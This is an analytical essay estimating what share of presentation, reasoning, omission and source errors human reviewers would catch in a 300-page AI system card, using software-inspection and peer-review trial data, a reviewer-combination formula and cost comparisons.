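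People who read a technical document alone often catch between a fifth and a third of the errors that can be detected from the document itself. BMJ reviewers and NASA's readers of general requirements documents both fall in that range, but people looking for mismatched numbers in the heart study did far worse. In every case where researchers knew the total number of errors, more readers caught more of them, but fewer than they would have if they had missed errors independently of one another.

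Apart from the combined result of the nine railway teams, the two highest figures come from code. IBM's inspectors could compare each line with an approved design. Their program would fill about 165 pages at JPL's 38 lines to a page, and they spent more than three staff hours per page. A 300-page card would take nearly 1,000 staff hours at that pace. The students who found 67% worked much faster, but according to Porter and colleagues, the planted defects were of the types the students' procedure was designed to find.

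The AI reviews differ from the rest because nobody knows how many defects the documents contained. Porter and colleagues think the most accurate way to count defects is to follow a product through testing and use and record those that appear. That works poorly for a system card, because nobody runs a card the way a tester runs a program, and most readers stop looking at it when the next model comes out.

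### Building the estimate

Reviewers catch a defect only if their material makes it possible to find and at least one of them notices it. For each class of defect,

share caught = share that the material lets reviewers find × share of those that the reviewers notice

The second factor has to allow for reviewers missing the same defects. A simple rule does this. If one reviewer has a chance *p* of noticing an average defect, and *k* reviewers have already missed a particular one, then

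chance that the next reviewer notices it = 2*p* / (2 + *k*)

With *p* = 30%, the first reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a given problem. The second has a 20% chance of noticing it if the first missed it, and the third has a 15% chance if both missed it. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85), or 52%. If the reviewers were independent, it would be 66%.

The 2 in the rule comes from fitting it to the nine railway teams. It also comes close to the results of the other trials that used many teams:

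| Trial | One team alone | Number of teams | Rule's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control (used for the fit) | 35% | 9 | 78% | 78% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 39% | 7 | 79% | 83% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 36% | 8 | 77% | 76% |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 23% | 8 | 60% | 62% |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 20% | 7 | 52% | 59% |

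These teams were students reviewing short documents. The rule is also fairly accurate for professionals who worked individually. In NASA's 1995 trial, readers using the usual method found 25% of the defects in general documents when working alone, and simulated teams of three found 48%. The rule predicts 45% for teams of three.

The next table gives the chance that one person reading at a reasonable pace notices a defect that can be found from the material.

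| Defect | One reader's chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation error | 10–30% | Experienced readers of the heart study at the low end, NASA's requirements readers at the high end |
| Reasoning error | 25–35% | The two BMJ trials |
| Omission | 10–30% | Judgement, based on one measured rate of about 20% |
| Source error | 10–30% | Judgement; no measurements exist |

The measured rate for omissions is the one for medical trial reports in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

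The share of defects that the material lets reviewers find depends on access. Every figure in this table is a judgement.

| Defect | Colleague with the draft | Internal team with company files | External team with raw data and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation error | 50–80% | 80–95% | 80–95% |
| Reasoning error | 60–90% | 80–95% | 80–95% |
| Omission | 30–60% | 50–80% | 60–85% |
| Source error | 0–5% | 10–30% | 30–60% |

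A little evidence supports the first column. Someone with only the text could have spotted roughly half of the 13 presentation errors that Anthropic corrected in its 2026 changelogs. Four of the seven problems that METR found with the Opus 4.6 staff survey were also detectable without confidential information.

### Three reviews of one card

The ranges below combine those inputs. For the two teams, the upper figures also include 10 percentage points for assigned questions, roughly the advantage that assigned perspectives gave at Bosch Telecom. The lower figures leave this out because some repetitions of the reading experiments found little or no benefit. For example, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently tested scenarios and got results that partly differed from the original ones.

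| | Colleague, one day | Three internal reviewers, two weeks | Four external reviewers, two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 8 | 240 | 1,280 |
| Presentation errors caught | 3–12% | 16–59% | 19–65% |
| Reasoning errors caught | 8–16% | 36–65% | 41–71% |
| Omissions caught | 2–9% | 10–50% | 14–58% |
| Source errors caught | Under 1% | 2–19% | 7–41% |

The percentages are whole numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are much less precise than that.

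A colleague with one eight-hour day, reading 15 to 20 pages an hour, can read 120 to 160 pages, or about half the card. The estimate for this review is therefore half the single-reader rates. The colleague could skim all 300 pages instead, but would probably notice less on each.

The choice of pages matters most. A colleague who spends the day on the half of the card with the main safety conclusions could catch 15% to 32% of the reasoning errors there, but would catch nothing in the other half. This is probably better than starting at page 1 and stopping when time runs out.

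Three internal reviewers with two weeks would have 80 hours each. Reading the whole card at 15 pages an hour would take each of them 20 hours, leaving 60 for assigned questions. One reviewer might check every number in the card against the others and against the results files. Another could write down what test each conclusion needs before looking at the test the developer ran. The third could compare the card with the company's safety policy, product plans and earlier cards.

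The estimate for presentation errors depends mainly on how thoroughly the reviewer checks the numbers. If the card has ten numbers a page and each takes a minute to check, checking all 3,000 takes 50 hours, which fits in the fortnight. If a reviewer who checks them all notices 80% of the errors that can be found from the material, which is another judgement, the lower figure for presentation errors rises from 16% to 64%.

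*An external team with two months* has 1,280 hours if four people work full time for eight weeks. It has raw test data, samples of training records and interviews with staff. It does only slightly better than the internal team on presentation and reasoning errors, because one more reader adds little, but its range for source errors is much higher.

That advantage depends on the training records. If the company provides only test results, the share of source errors the team could find might fall to 10–30%, and its catch rate to 2–20%, about the same as the internal team's. METR did not have these records for its reviews of Opus 4.6. Interviews can partly make up for missing records. In 2025, for example, METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct its account.

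None of these reviews has a meaningful overall catch rate, because nobody knows the mix of defects in a card. Based on the internal team's upper figures, the team would catch 55% of the defects if 90% were presentation errors and 10% were source errors, but 23% if those proportions were reversed.

### Limits of the comparison with software

Software requirements are a good model for some parts of a system card. Both are long technical documents, and reviewers look for similar problems in them, such as missing cases and inconsistent statements. But JPL's requirements inspectors had training and a checklist written for that type of document, and no established equivalent exists for system cards.

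A requirements document describes what programmers should build, while a system card is also meant to persuade readers that a model is safe. A confident conclusion may make readers less critical, as the medical trial with two versions of a paper suggests. The inspection experiments didn't test for this effect.

Reviewers of a system card also need a wider range of expertise than software inspectors, most of whom were programmers reading about software. One card may cover virology, hacking, model training and statistics. In its May 2026 review, METR did not deeply investigate whether progress in AI research gives early warning of danger in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A team of four may have only one person who can judge the virology tests, and in that case the estimate overstates the team's chances of finding errors in that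 section.

A system card can also contain errors that are visible only when two sections are compared. Porter and colleagues cite studies in which almost half the defects that testers found were in the interfaces between parts of a program, which suggests that inspections often miss such defects. The sections of a system card depend on each other in a similar way. For example, the conclusions in the misuse section may depend on a monitor reading every conversation, while the monitor described in the safeguards section reads only a sample. Reviewers are more likely to miss this kind of contradiction when the card is divided among specialists.

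AI developers may leave something out of a safety document on purpose, to protect trade secrets or avoid criticism. The omissions in the software experiments were either accidental or planted by researchers. Even an innocent omission can be hard to judge. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report said that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The Opus 4.6 report had no such condition, which METR called a significant issue. The newer report also dropped one of the nine risk pathways, leaks of company secrets, but METR agreed that the remaining eight were enough. An outsider who compared the two reports would notice both changes but might not know which one mattered.

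METR relies heavily on companies' cooperation and acknowledges that its 2026 assessment of four companies was "not designed to provide robust accountability". The estimate likewise assumes that the developer answers questions honestly. If the developer doesn't, the figures for omissions and source errors are too high.

Finally, system cards have release dates, just as software projects have deadlines. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one release of AT&T's telephone-switching software from 60 weeks to 70. AI companies work on much shorter cycles. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the time between major releases at roughly 110 days. Anthropic published at least six system cards between February 5 and September 1, 2026, or about one every six weeks. An external team that started a two-month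 review on release day would often finish after the next card had come out.

### Why the estimate may be too low

System card reviewers have advantages that the readers in the experiments lacked. They can ask the authors what a sentence means or how they calculated a figure. They are also professionals whose employer wants the errors found, whereas many of the readers in the experiments were students or unpaid volunteers. Some of those readers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper.

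A company can also choose its reviewers. Students in the Lund experiment differed greatly in how well they reviewed, even when they read from the same perspective. The estimate uses averages, so a team of unusually good readers should do better than the estimate.

AI models may raise the figures further. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that almost everything Fable 5 flagged in one draft was "spot on". This suggests few false alarms, though it doesn't show how many errors the model missed. A model can compare every pair of numbers in a card without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, so a review that uses one well would probably catch more presentation errors than human catch rates suggest.

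### Why it may be too high

The experiments used short documents. The longest specification in the reading experiments had 31 pages, and a medical paper is shorter. Nobody has tested whether people would still catch a quarter of the reasoning errors 250 pages into a document.

Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than real ones. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the BMJ's reviewers in the training trial most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Biased randomisation is a well-known problem in medical trials, but many of the tests in a system card are only a few months old, and reviewers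 have had little time to learn how they go wrong.

Reviewers at the same company may share more blind spots than the student teams did. They may have helped design the tests, or have the same mistaken belief about how the model was trained. The rule for combining reviewers doesn't account for this overlap.

The shares of errors that reviewers could find are also guesses. If reviewers with raw data could find 10% of source errors rather than 30%, the external team's lower figure falls from 7% to 2%. And finding an error doesn't guarantee a correction, because a company can disagree with the reviewer or run out of time.

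The estimate is probably too low for presentation errors, which a company can now check thoroughly with little effort. It is more likely too high than too low for omissions and source errors, because the experiments rarely tested anything like a hidden fact or a fault in a training run. The arguments for raising and lowering the estimate are more evenly balanced for reasoning errors, but the length of a card and the novelty of its tests are good reasons to doubt the upper end of the range.

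### What each improvement costs

For the colleague with one day, adding hours is the most efficient way to improve the review. Another 12 hours would let them finish all 300 pages at 15 pages an hour, and would roughly double the number of problems they can expect to find. The benefit of further time is uncertain. In the costume shop trials, teams that had twice as long did no better, though their document was only two pages.

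Each additional reader needs about 20 hours for the whole card, not counting meetings. If each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a given defect, the share of defects noticed by at least one reader rises from 30% with one reader to 44% with two, 52% with three and 58% with four. The second reader adds 14 percentage points and the fourth adds 6. A fifth reader with the same skills is rarely worth the money, but one with a speciality the others lack may be.

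A reading technique takes reviewers little extra time once someone has written the questions. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained BMJ reviewers took 117 minutes and untrained ones 109. But the benefit of the training soon shrank, so a company would do better to give reviewers questions for each card than to rely on a single course.

Reviewers also have to answer the questions. Cochrane found that emailed reminders about a checklist probably made little or no difference. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool that took 119 junior researchers, none of whom had reviewed a trial before, through the checklist items. They correctly judged an average of 6.4 of nine parts of a report, compared with 5.0 for the usual reviewers. These scores include parts correctly judged to be adequate,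 so they aren't catch rates, but the tool probably helps reviewers notice omissions.

Giving reviewers more access is the only option that helps much with source errors, but it can be expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess that even a basic audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors technical information lets them give better assurance but makes leaks more likely. They suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having auditors work in a secure room. Using employees as auditors reduces the security risk but raises doubts about independence, so Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

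Some access takes little effort to arrange because the right person already has it. Redwood Research estimates that an employee could have noticed the larger training error in Opus 4.6 within a few hours.
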